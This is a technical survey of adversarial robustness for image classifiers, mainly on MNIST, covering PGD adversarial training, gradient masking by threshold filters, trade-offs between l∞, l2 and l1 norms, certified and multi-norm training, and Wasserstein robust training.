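| PGD on the difference in logits | 40 | 1 | 94.0 |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3 |
| PGD, transferred from a second network trained the same way | 100 | 20 | 95.7 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The 93.2% accuracy under attack was measured with the same attack the network had trained against, and a longer attack with more starts made it misclassify roughly another 390 of the 10,000 test images. Attacks transferred from other networks caused far fewer errors, even when the other network differed only in its random initial weights.

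### Many maxima of similar height

Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD partly because its restarts led to distant maxima with similar losses. In each run the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and no final value was an extreme outlier. The changes to the image that produced these maxima were nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of these changes pointed against the gradient at the original image.

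Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the similar losses cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradient steps from random points almost never reach. The similar losses are also relevant to the uniqueness problem, because when many distant maxima have nearly the same loss, a weight update that lowers one may well raise another. Fresh random starts probably help, since the network trains on different maxima over time.

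Images with similar losses can also receive different labels. Suppose one attacked image gives the true digit a probability of 0.4 and a single rival 0.6. The network misreads it, and the loss is 0.92. Another gives the true digit 0.3 and splits the rest evenly among the nine other digits, at about 0.08 each. The network reads this one correctly, although the loss is higher, at 1.20. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy selects the second image and so fails to cause an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the standard objective for using this kind of substitute for the error rate. Cevher's slides present their alternative, in which the attacker maximises each wrong digit's lead over the true one separately and keeps the image with the largest lead.

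### The public challenge

In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues published their code in *mnist challenge* (2017) and invited attacks on a second network, trained in the same way, whose weights they kept secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The best entry in this phase came from AdvGAN, a network trained to generate adversarial examples, and reduced accuracy to 92.76%. An attack computed on three adversarially trained copies reduced it to 93.54%, and PGD computed on an ordinary network reduced it to 96.81%.

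The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for attacks that used them. It shows how slowly accuracy fell from then on:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | November 2017 | 92.52 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62 |
| Logit difference for the best target digit | May 2018 | 88.85 |
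| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79 |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42 |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36 |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13 |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00 |

Mądry and colleagues stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. Restarting PGD 50 times had lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and all later attacks together lowered it by only another 1.62. Nearly half of that further drop came from the May 2018 entry, which targeted the most effective wrong digit for each image and so avoided the weakness of the cross-entropy loss.

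Two attacks that don't use the network's gradients help check whether its accuracy depends on misleading gradients. If it did, a random search should have done far better than PGD. *Square Attack* (2019), a random search, lowered accuracy to 88.25%, 0.12 points short of the best gradient-based result its authors knew of. The attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) lowered it to 91.47%, averaging 233 queries per successful attack. At this budget and in this norm, the conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient-based attack has held up well. In l2, by contrast, PGD badly overestimated the robustness of a network trained this way.

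Even 88.00% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the leaderboard scores each attack separately instead of keeping the worst result for each image.

### Small networks and weak training attacks

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of the network. They began with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled these numbers, up to 16 times the originals. They trained networks of each size on clean images, or on FGSM or PGD images made with a budget of 0.3.

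The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave the same digit for every image. No attack can change such an answer, but it is right only about a tenth of the time. Under the training objective, this is a reasonable solution for a network that cannot do better. Giving every digit a probability of 0.1 produces a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, on every image, whereas the loss is 4.6 if an attack can lower the true digit's probability to 0.01. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD images fell. Mądry and colleagues explain that larger networks are needed because separating whole boxes of permitted images requires a more complicated boundary than separating single points.

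A larger network did not make up for a weak training attack. The 32- and 64-filter network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 99.9% of FGSM test images, but only 92.9% of clean images and 0.0% of PGD images. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because FGSM uses the true label to compute its changes, which form a narrow set of patterns that can reveal the label. This problem is known as label leaking. Doubling the number of filters again left accuracy under PGD at 0.0%. At smaller budgets, FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

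The failure has another cause besides label leaking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a network can achieve a low loss on FGSM images either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that bends so sharply near each image that the gradient there gives FGSM a poor direction. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient doesn't help find them. In their MNIST experiments, they prevented label leaking by computing FGSM from the network's predicted digit instead of the true one. For one convolutional network, the loss from a single step was 17% of the loss from a strong iterative attack before FGSM training and about 0% afterwards. For a fully connected network, whose loss remained closer to linear, the ratio was still 16% after training.

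Adding a small random step before the gradient step makes the attack less susceptible to misleading gradients, but training on this attack also failed to make the network robust to stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way and obtained over 90% accuracy against the same attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Thresholds in the first layer

The PGD-trained network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights, and they found it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter normally combines neighbouring pixels, but each of these scaled one pixel, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero, computing ReLU(αx − β). The first layer therefore output three copies of the image, cut off at different brightness levels.

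The table shows what this does to a pixel at a budget of 0.3, using α = 1 and β = 0.3 as an example, and compares it with a hard cut that turns pixels below 0.5 black and all others white.

| Original pixel | Range under attack | After a hard cut at 0.5 | After ReLU(x − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (full ink) | 0.7 to 1 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 (edge of a stroke) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 0.4 |

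The hard cut lets an attacker exploit only the grey pixels. The ReLU filter also removes every change to the background, which makes up most of the image, but it lets through some of the change to the ink. Such filters suit a particular budget, and the network's accuracy drops sharply soon after the budget exceeds 0.3.

Deeper in the network, the second layer's weights were also sparser than usual, and the final layer's constant terms favoured some digits over others, with a similar pattern in the public and secret networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily. They then built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD made it misclassify every test image.

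Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a simpler change, rounding the input of an ordinary network to black and white. An iterative attack at 0.3 then produced an error of at most 11.4%, about the same as for Mądry's network. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack at 0.3 can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 rounded pixels, nearly all of them at the edges of strokes. The 11.4% may be too low, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere and can hamper a gradient-based attack, but the limit on flipped pixels holds for any attack at this budget.

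### Why binary data need fewer examples

Schmidt and colleagues compared two artificial datasets to explain in theory why thresholds help so much. In the first, each example has d entries, and the two classes have means θ and −θ, whose entries are about 1 in size. Every entry also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as high as a small constant times d^(1/4) and so can be much larger than 1.

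A learner who sees a single example x with label y = ±1 can use w = yx as a linear classifier. For a new example, w·x has a signal of about d, and the noise is small enough to keep the error below 1%. But each entry of w is mostly noise of size σ, so an attacker who moves every entry of the new example by ε against the classifier shifts w·x by about εσd, which can far exceed d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n and the attacker's shift to about εσd/√n. To bring this shift below d, the learner needs about ε²σ² examples, or on the order of ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed with substantially fewer, apart from a logarithmic factor.

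In the second dataset, every entry is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. As with the first dataset, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. Thresholding each entry at zero, however, undoes any change smaller than 1. Robust accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy, so one example is enough for both.

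MNIST resembles the second dataset, and experiments supported the prediction. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed threshold filters, ReLU(x − ε) for the background and ReLU(1 − x − ε) for the ink. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, the filters gave nearly the best robustness known at the time without any adversarial training. This is consistent with the failure of Mądry's hand-built network if that test used the larger budget of 0.3, as seems likely, because much more of the change to the ink gets through at that budget. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take values across the whole range.

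Tramèr and colleagues showed that both defences depended heavily on the attacker staying within the l∞ budget. When they rotated each digit by 20° before an iterative attack at 0.3, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and Mądry's, although each misread fewer than 5% of the rotated digits without an attack. Rotating a digit on a pixel grid usually creates more grey pixels, which may be part of the reason. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50% for both networks.

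## Why robustness in one norm may not carry over to the other

Mądry and colleagues trained their network only against l∞ attacks, but they also tested it in l2. PGD with 100 steps found no adversarial examples even at an l2 budget of 4.5, about half the length of an average digit. They did not believe the result, because changes of that size can turn one digit into another. They then tried the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the network returns, and it succeeded with much smaller changes. Schott and colleagues measured a median l2 change of 1.4 for this attack, whereas the PGD results implied a median above 5.

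### A loss surface with steps

Adversarial examples existed, but following the network's gradients did not lead to them. Mądry's group suspected that the threshold filters in the first layer were masking the gradient, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019) worked out how in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

In a hypothetical classifier that chooses between two digits, one background pixel has brightness x, and the true digit's logit exceeds the other's by m = 2 − 5 × ReLU(x − 0.3). The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + exp(−m)).

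| Brightness x | Lead of the true digit | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 4.1 |

The label changes once the black pixel is brighter than 0.7. An l∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot make it that bright, but an l2 attacker with a budget of 1 can. PGD nevertheless measures a slope of 0 at the black pixel, so its gradient steps do not brighten it. The Boundary Attack, which does not use slopes, can start from a misread image in which this pixel is white and darken it to just above 0.7, where the label is still wrong.

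In the real network the slope on the flat part is not exactly zero, because the other filters keep very small weights. PGD therefore still takes full-sized l2 steps, but their direction depends on these small weights and not on where extra ink would most increase the loss. The attacker has to concentrate the change on a few pixels, because an l2 budget of 2 spread over all 784 pixels brightens each by only 0.071, far below the threshold. The same budget can raise eight background pixels to 0.7, but the gradient gives almost no information about which pixels to choose.

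Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss to check this account. For a test image, they computed one change with PGD and another with a gradient-free attack, then measured the loss at combinations of the two. In both plots, one for l2 and one for l1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), the loss stayed flat and then rose in sharp steps. The gradient-free attack had succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had searched.

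Tramèr and Boneh's account also explains why PGD works so well on the same network in l∞. The filters switch on at about 0.3 and 0.7, so at an l∞ budget of 0.3 hardly any pixel crosses a threshold, and PGD climbs a smooth, if rather flat, surface. They object that an earlier explanation, that adversarial training makes gradients very small, would not account for PGD's success in l∞.

They also compared attacks on several networks of their own, all with Mądry's architecture. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images at an l2 budget of 2. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

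| Training | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Boundary Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 11.0 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| l∞ attacks | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| l2 attacks | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

The two gradient-based attacks do more damage than the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network and the l2-trained one, as expected, since they use more information. On the l∞-trained network, the Boundary Attack does more damage than either, by more than 60 points. An evaluator who ran only gradient-based attacks would conclude that l∞ training protects against l2 attacks slightly better than l2 training does.

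### Robustness in the norm that training left out

Croce and Hein measured even lower accuracies for Mądry's published network using FAB, their attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They also tested a network trained with l2 PGD. All accuracies are percentages, measured on 500 images.

| l2 budget | l∞-trained: PGD, 1 start | l∞-trained: PGD, 100 starts | l∞-trained: FAB, 1 start | l∞-trained: FAB, 100 starts | l2-trained: PGD, 100 starts | l2-trained: FAB, 100 starts |
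|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 47.0 | 12.2 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| 2 | 77.8 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 0.2 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| 2.5 | 68.2 | 36.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 11.0 |

The two attacks' results differ by at most two points on the l2-trained network but by up to 65 on the l∞-trained one. Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to using the gradient's direction but not its length, but this can't be the whole reason because l2 PGD also discards the length. The size of FAB's steps probably matters too. FAB's estimate of the distance to the boundary grows as the gradient shrinks, so a tiny gradient produces a very long step, which can push many pixels over their thresholds at once. DeepFool makes similar jumps and also reaches misclassified images, but at an average l2 distance of 4.95, whereas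 FAB moves back towards the original image and ends at an average of 1.12.

The average size of FAB's successful changes gives a quick comparison across norms:

| Training | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.066 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| l∞ attacks | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
| l2 attacks | 0.170 | 2.24 | 12.16 |

Training against l∞ attacks multiplied the average l∞ distance by five but increased the l2 distance by only 12%. Changing five pixels by 0.5 each gives an l2 distance of 1.12. In l1, the l∞-trained network is easier to attack than the undefended one. Training against l2 attacks carried over much better, more than doubling the distance in all three norms, but it protects less against l∞ attacks than l∞ training does. At an l∞ budget of 0.2, the l2-trained network keeps at most 24.4% accuracy, while the l∞-trained network keeps about 94%.

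Even among networks trained without adversarial examples, the robustness ranking can depend on the norm. Khoury (2020) trained MNIST networks with five optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while adaptive methods such as Adam, Adagrad and RMSprop adjust it for each weight. Khoury scored each network from 0 to 1 by its average accuracy under attack over a range of budgets.

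| Optimiser | l∞ score | l2 score |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 |

RMSprop comes first in l∞ and joint last in l2, and plain SGD does the opposite. Khoury's theory had suggested a different result, because SGD's solution to an artificial linear problem was more robust than the adaptive methods' in both norms. However, Khoury tuned the optimisers' settings separately for each norm and seems to have trained one final network per combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance. After adversarial training, the optimisers' scores were much closer, ranging from 0.61 to 0.66 for l∞ and from 0.51 to 0.56 for l2.

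### Limiting how far the outputs can move

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, built digit classifiers in which each logit differs between any two images by at most the l2 distance between them. A change of l2 length ε can therefore lower the top logit by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so no attack can change the label while ε is less than half the gap between the two largest logits.

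A network has this property if no layer increases distances. Qian and Wegman divide each weight matrix W by an upper bound on how much it can stretch a vector. To calculate the bound, they find the largest sum of absolute values in any row of WᵀW, do the same for WWᵀ, and take the square root of the smaller result. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the bound is √3, about 1.73, which is a little more than the true maximum stretch of 1.62.

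A network could satisfy the limit by shrinking all its outputs, but the leads would then be tiny and the guarantee useless. Qian and Wegman therefore added a term to the loss that rewards large leads, and replaced operations that shrink distances unnecessarily. An ordinary ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0, so their network outputs the negative part of each value as well as the positive part. They also replaced max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a window, with the l2 length of all the values. The average lead on MNIST was 2.8, enough to guarantee an l2 radius of 1.4 for an image with that lead.

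They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at an l2 budget of 3 with more and more iterations. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Network | No attack | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations | 10,000 iterations | 1,000,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 70.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| l∞-trained | 98.5 | 91.7 | 51.5 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Nonexpansive | 98.7 | 77.6 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
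| Nonexpansive, with adversarial training | 98.2 | 75.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The l∞-trained network came from Mądry's public challenge, and its accuracy was still falling after 100,000 iterations. For one image of a 0, the attack found an adversarial change of length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and one of length 2.1 after 10,000. Even a million iterations missed adversarial examples for some images, since FAB later reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 0 at this budget with ten starts of 100 iterations each. The nonexpansive networks' accuracy levelled off early, which makes undiscovered adversarial examples less likely but doesn't rule them out. A budget of 3 is more than twice the guaranteed radius of an average image, so most of the accuracy that remains at this budget is unproven.

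Qian and Wegman compared their nonexpansive networks with an l∞-trained one because published results suggested that l∞ training gave more l2 robustness than l2 training did. Croce and Hein found the opposite on MNIST, so gradient masking had probably made the l∞-trained network look like the stronger baseline. Croce and Hein's l2-trained network kept 17.2% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack at a budget of 3, and 10.2% against PGD. Qian and Wegman's networks seem somewhat better, although the two groups used different attack settings.

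### Classifying by generating digits

Schott and colleagues took the weakness in l2 as one of several signs that Mądry's network had not learned what digits look like. Changing a median of four pixels was enough to fool it, compared with nine for an undefended network. It also classified some unrecognisable images, made by adjusting random noise, as a particular digit with a probability above 90%. The changes that fooled it were visible but made little sense to people. Schott and colleagues described the network as overfitting to the l∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh call that word somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

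As an alternative, Schott and colleagues proposed "analysis by synthesis" (ABS), which classifies an image by trying to reproduce it. They train ten generative models, one per digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, whose decoder G turns a short list of numbers z, the code, into an image. To classify an image x, ABS searches each model for the code that gives the highest score:

score for digit c = max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − K(z) ]

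The first term penalises a poor match between the generated image and x, and K(z) penalises unusual codes. The constant σ is fixed. The search tries 8,000 random codes, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score.

If the attacker moves x by an l2 distance of ε, the distance from x to every generated image changes by at most ε. Leaving out K for simplicity, if the best 3 is at distance a from x and the best rival digit is at distance b, the label 3 is safe as long as a + ε < b − ε, which means ε < (b − a)/2. With a = 3 and b = 5, no change shorter than 1 can alter the answer. The full version of this argument gave an average guaranteed radius of 0.69, provided the search had found the best codes.

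The researchers also tested a binary variant, which first rounds every pixel to black or white, and compared both with other classifiers. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest successful change, then the accuracy at a fixed budget.

| Classifier | l2 (budget 1.5) | l∞ (budget 0.3) | Pixels changed (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
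| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| l∞-trained network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS is clearly the best in l2 and nearly the worst in l∞, and rounding reverses this. Both results fit how the classifiers work. ABS compares images by l2 distance, and a faint haze that is small in l∞ is large in l2. Rounding removes the haze but helps an l2 attacker, who now only has to move a black pixel to 0.5 for the classifier to treat it as white. That halves the length of the change, and the median length for ABS does fall by nearly half, from 2.3 to 1.3.

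These accuracies are upper bounds, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that ABS might have an unfair advantage because an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through its search. They estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for ABS. The attack finds the best-matching generated image of a wrong digit, moves the input 1% of the way towards it, and repeats until the label changes. This attack alone left ABS with 85% accuracy in l2, compared with 80% under all attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of ABS classified only 54% of unattacked images correctly.

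### A case where the norms must conflict

None of these classifiers is robust in both l∞ and l2. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple statistical model, no classifier can be robust in both l∞ and l1.

Each example in their model has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with high probability, say 95%. Suppose there are 784 weak features, each with mean 0.107y and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum has a mean of 84y and a standard deviation of 28, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

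An l∞ attacker with a budget of 0.214 can shift every weak feature to the mean of the opposite class, which moves their average sum from 84 to −84. The strong feature drops only from 1 to 0.786 and keeps its sign. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the l∞ attack, and one that relies on the weak features resists the l1 attack.

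No classifier can resist both attacks. After the l∞ attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1. An example of class −1 after the l1 attack looks statistically the same, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature to match class +1. Any answer the classifier gives for such inputs is right for one class and wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and it does no better on average than a classifier that always answers +1.

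The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, but l2 is its own dual, so the proof does not cover l∞ paired with l2. In this example, though, flipping the strong feature also has l2 length 2, so the accuracies at l∞ 0.214 and l2 2 cannot add up to more than 100% either. Less accuracy can be lost under l2, since a classifier that uses only the weak features keeps about 84% accuracy at the l2 budget, compared with 99.8% at the l1 budget. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complicated than this model. For MNIST, the theorem makes a conflict plausible but does not show that one is unavoidable.

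### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh also trained MNIST networks against l∞, l2 and l1 attacks together, at budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. They attacked each image in all three norms, then trained either on only the version with the highest loss (the "max" strategy) or on all three versions (the "avg" strategy). They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in every norm.

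| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| l2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| l1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Avg strategy | 97.3 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Max strategy | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

Joint training is much better than training in one norm, but a network that matched each specialist in its own norm could have reached 71.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. The jointly trained networks also learned thresholds to resist the l∞ attacks, and these thresholds kept the attacks used in training from finding l2 and l1 adversarial examples. At the l2 budget, the max-trained network had 75.7% accuracy against PGD but 59.7% against the Boundary Attack.

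The l∞-trained network has a lower loss on l2 PGD images than the l2-trained network, so thresholds would have been a better solution to the l2 training problem, as measured by loss on PGD images. The l2-trained network is robust only because its training found a worse solution. This is a problem for adversarial training in general, because researchers had assumed that training against a strong multi-step attack would prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks instead, or extending provable defences to several norms, and expected both to require a lot of computation.

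An attacker could also mix norms within one image, for example by using half of the l∞ budget and half of the l1 budget. This gains nothing against a linear classifier, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the effects of the two full attacks and cannot exceed the larger one. On a jointly trained CIFAR-10 network, mixing l∞ and l1 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh left out the corresponding MNIST test because of the masking.

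Maini and colleagues combined the norms at every step of the training attack. From the current image, their multi steepest descent takes one l∞ step, one l2 step and one l1 step, projects each result back to its own budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. Unlike separate attacks, it can therefore switch norms along the way. At the same three budgets, this raised accuracy against all norms to 58.4%, well above both ABS models and the max and avg strategies, which reached at most 42.1% in their tests. Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for the max strategy, so differences in attacks or training account for several points. The new attack still follows gradients, so in principle thresholds could make it fail too.

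Certified accuracy avoids this problem because a proof doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a method for l∞ and l2 together. It builds on interval bound propagation, which takes a range of values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, the range that each logit could take. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the true digit's logit is higher than the upper bound on every other digit's logit. These ranges can be far too wide, so during training CURE first searches for an adversarial example and then computes ranges only for a small box around it. Training therefore still depends partly on gradients, although the final certification does not.

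Others had found that adversarial training in one norm transfers poorly to the other, and Jiang and colleagues found the same for certified training. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2, a network trained for l∞ certification had a certified l2 accuracy of 6.0%, and one trained for l2 had a certified l∞ accuracy of 0%. Their joint training method, CURE, improved certified accuracy against both norms together on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. One version of CURE adds the l∞ and l2 losses, another uses the larger of the two, and a third applies each norm to a random half of the batch. A further term makes the network's safety margins in the two norms more alike, so that gains in one norm do not come from images that fail in the other.

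## Training with a price on perturbation, and the stability of the loss surface

Adversarial training with PGD gives every image the same attack budget, but its search for the worst change is unreliable because the loss can have many peaks. Sinha and colleagues (2017, presented at ICLR 2018) proposed WRM (Wasserstein risk minimisation), which penalises the attacker for distance instead of setting a hard limit. With a large enough penalty and a smooth enough network, the search has a single peak, which gradient steps can approach reliably. WRM also gives an upper bound on the average loss under attack. Its MNIST tests were early evidence that robust networks have flatter loss surfaces around the images.

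### A budget shared by the whole dataset

WRM comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on every distribution of data near the one it has seen. Nearness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost per image at which an attacker can turn one collection of images into another. Sinha and colleagues set the cost of a change to the square of its l2 length and gave label changes an infinite cost, so the attacker can only alter pixels.

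The attacker may produce any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data. This distance is measured in squared l2 length, so an l2 budget of ε per image corresponds to ρ = ε². But ρ limits only the average, so the attacker can make smaller perturbations to images close to a decision boundary and larger ones to the others.

Suppose half the images in a dataset have a margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 3. An attacker limited to a perturbation of size 2 on each image can break only the first half, so the error is 50%. If the limit instead applies to the average squared perturbation, with ρ = 4, breaking the first half uses 0.5 of that average and leaves 3.5. Each harder image needs a squared perturbation of 9, so the attacker can break another 39% of the dataset, which raises the error to 89%.

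### From a budget to a price

Finding the worst distribution within ρ is intractable for a neural network. Duality, a standard technique for replacing a constraint with a price, splits the task into a separate problem for each image. Let L(x) be the loss on image x and γ the price per unit of squared distance. The surrogate loss is the highest loss the attacker can reach after subtracting the price:

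φ_γ(x) = max over x′ of [ L(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂² ]

For any attack whose average squared distance is at most ρ,

average loss under attack = average of (loss − γ × squared distance) + γ × average squared distance ≤ average φ_γ + γρ

The inequality holds for every γ, so the lowest value of the right-hand side over all γ is an upper bound on the worst average loss. Blanchet and Murthy had earlier proved that this bound equals the worst average loss.

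WRM fixes γ in advance, instead of searching for the best value, and minimises the average surrogate loss. For each training image, it starts at the clean image, takes 15 gradient steps to increase the loss minus the penalty on perturbation, and updates the weights at the image it reaches. It needs no projection, because the penalty keeps the attacker from moving too far. The budget ρ is therefore an outcome of training instead of a setting. Its final value, ρ̂, is the average squared distance that the attacker moves against the trained network. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as for other adversarial methods.

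### How far the attacker moves

If the loss is linear around an image, with gradient g, a change δ gains g·δ and costs γ‖δ‖₂². The attacker stops when the marginal gain equals the marginal cost, g = 2γδ, so the best change is

δ = g / (2γ)

The loss rises by ‖g‖₂²/(2γ), and the attacker pays half of that, which leaves a net gain of ‖g‖₂²/(4γ). For the gradient (6, −3, 2), which has length 7, a price of 35 gives a change of (0.086, −0.043, 0.029). This is the same as the l2 step with a budget of 0.1. The two methods differ once gradients vary between images:

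| Length of gradient | Distance at price 35 | Rise in loss | Distance with budget 0.1 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.2 | 2.80 | 0.1 | 1.40 |

To first order, PGD training in l2 minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the average gradient length, and WRM minimises the ordinary loss plus the average squared gradient length divided by 4γ. Because the length is squared, WRM's penalty falls mostly on images where the loss is steep.

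The same calculation gives the worst average loss for a fixed ρ. If G² is the average squared gradient length, the attacker's gain is the minimum over γ of γρ + G²/(4γ), which is G√ρ, reached at γ = G/(2√ρ). *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this formula for small budgets. For the three images in the table, G is 9.26 and the average gradient length is 8.17, so an attacker who can share a small budget among them gains 13% more than one who must move each image equally far.

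### When the search has a single peak

The loss of a real network also curves. Along one direction with slope g and curvature h, a step of δ changes the loss by gδ + hδ²/2, and subtracting the price γδ² leaves gδ − (γ − h/2)δ². This expression is concave, with a single peak, if h is less than 2γ. The attacker then moves by g/(2γ − h) and has a net gain of g²/(4γ − 2h). The table shows the effect of curvature for g = 0.5 and γ = 0.37, the value of γ that Sinha and colleagues used on MNIST.

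| Curvature h | Distance moved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | no peak | unlimited |

As the curvature of the loss approaches 2γ, about 0.74, the attacker's perturbation grows larger in norm than an average digit image. Above that value, the loss grows faster than the penalty on perturbation, and only the limits on pixel values bound the attack. The attacker's objective may then have several local maxima at the edges of the pixel range, and gradient steps can end at one that is not the highest.

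For a whole image, the loss must curve upwards by less than 2γ in every direction. Sinha and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the gradient of the loss never changes by more than L times the distance moved, and that γ is at least L. Their condition covers many cost functions, but for squared distance any γ above L/2 is enough.

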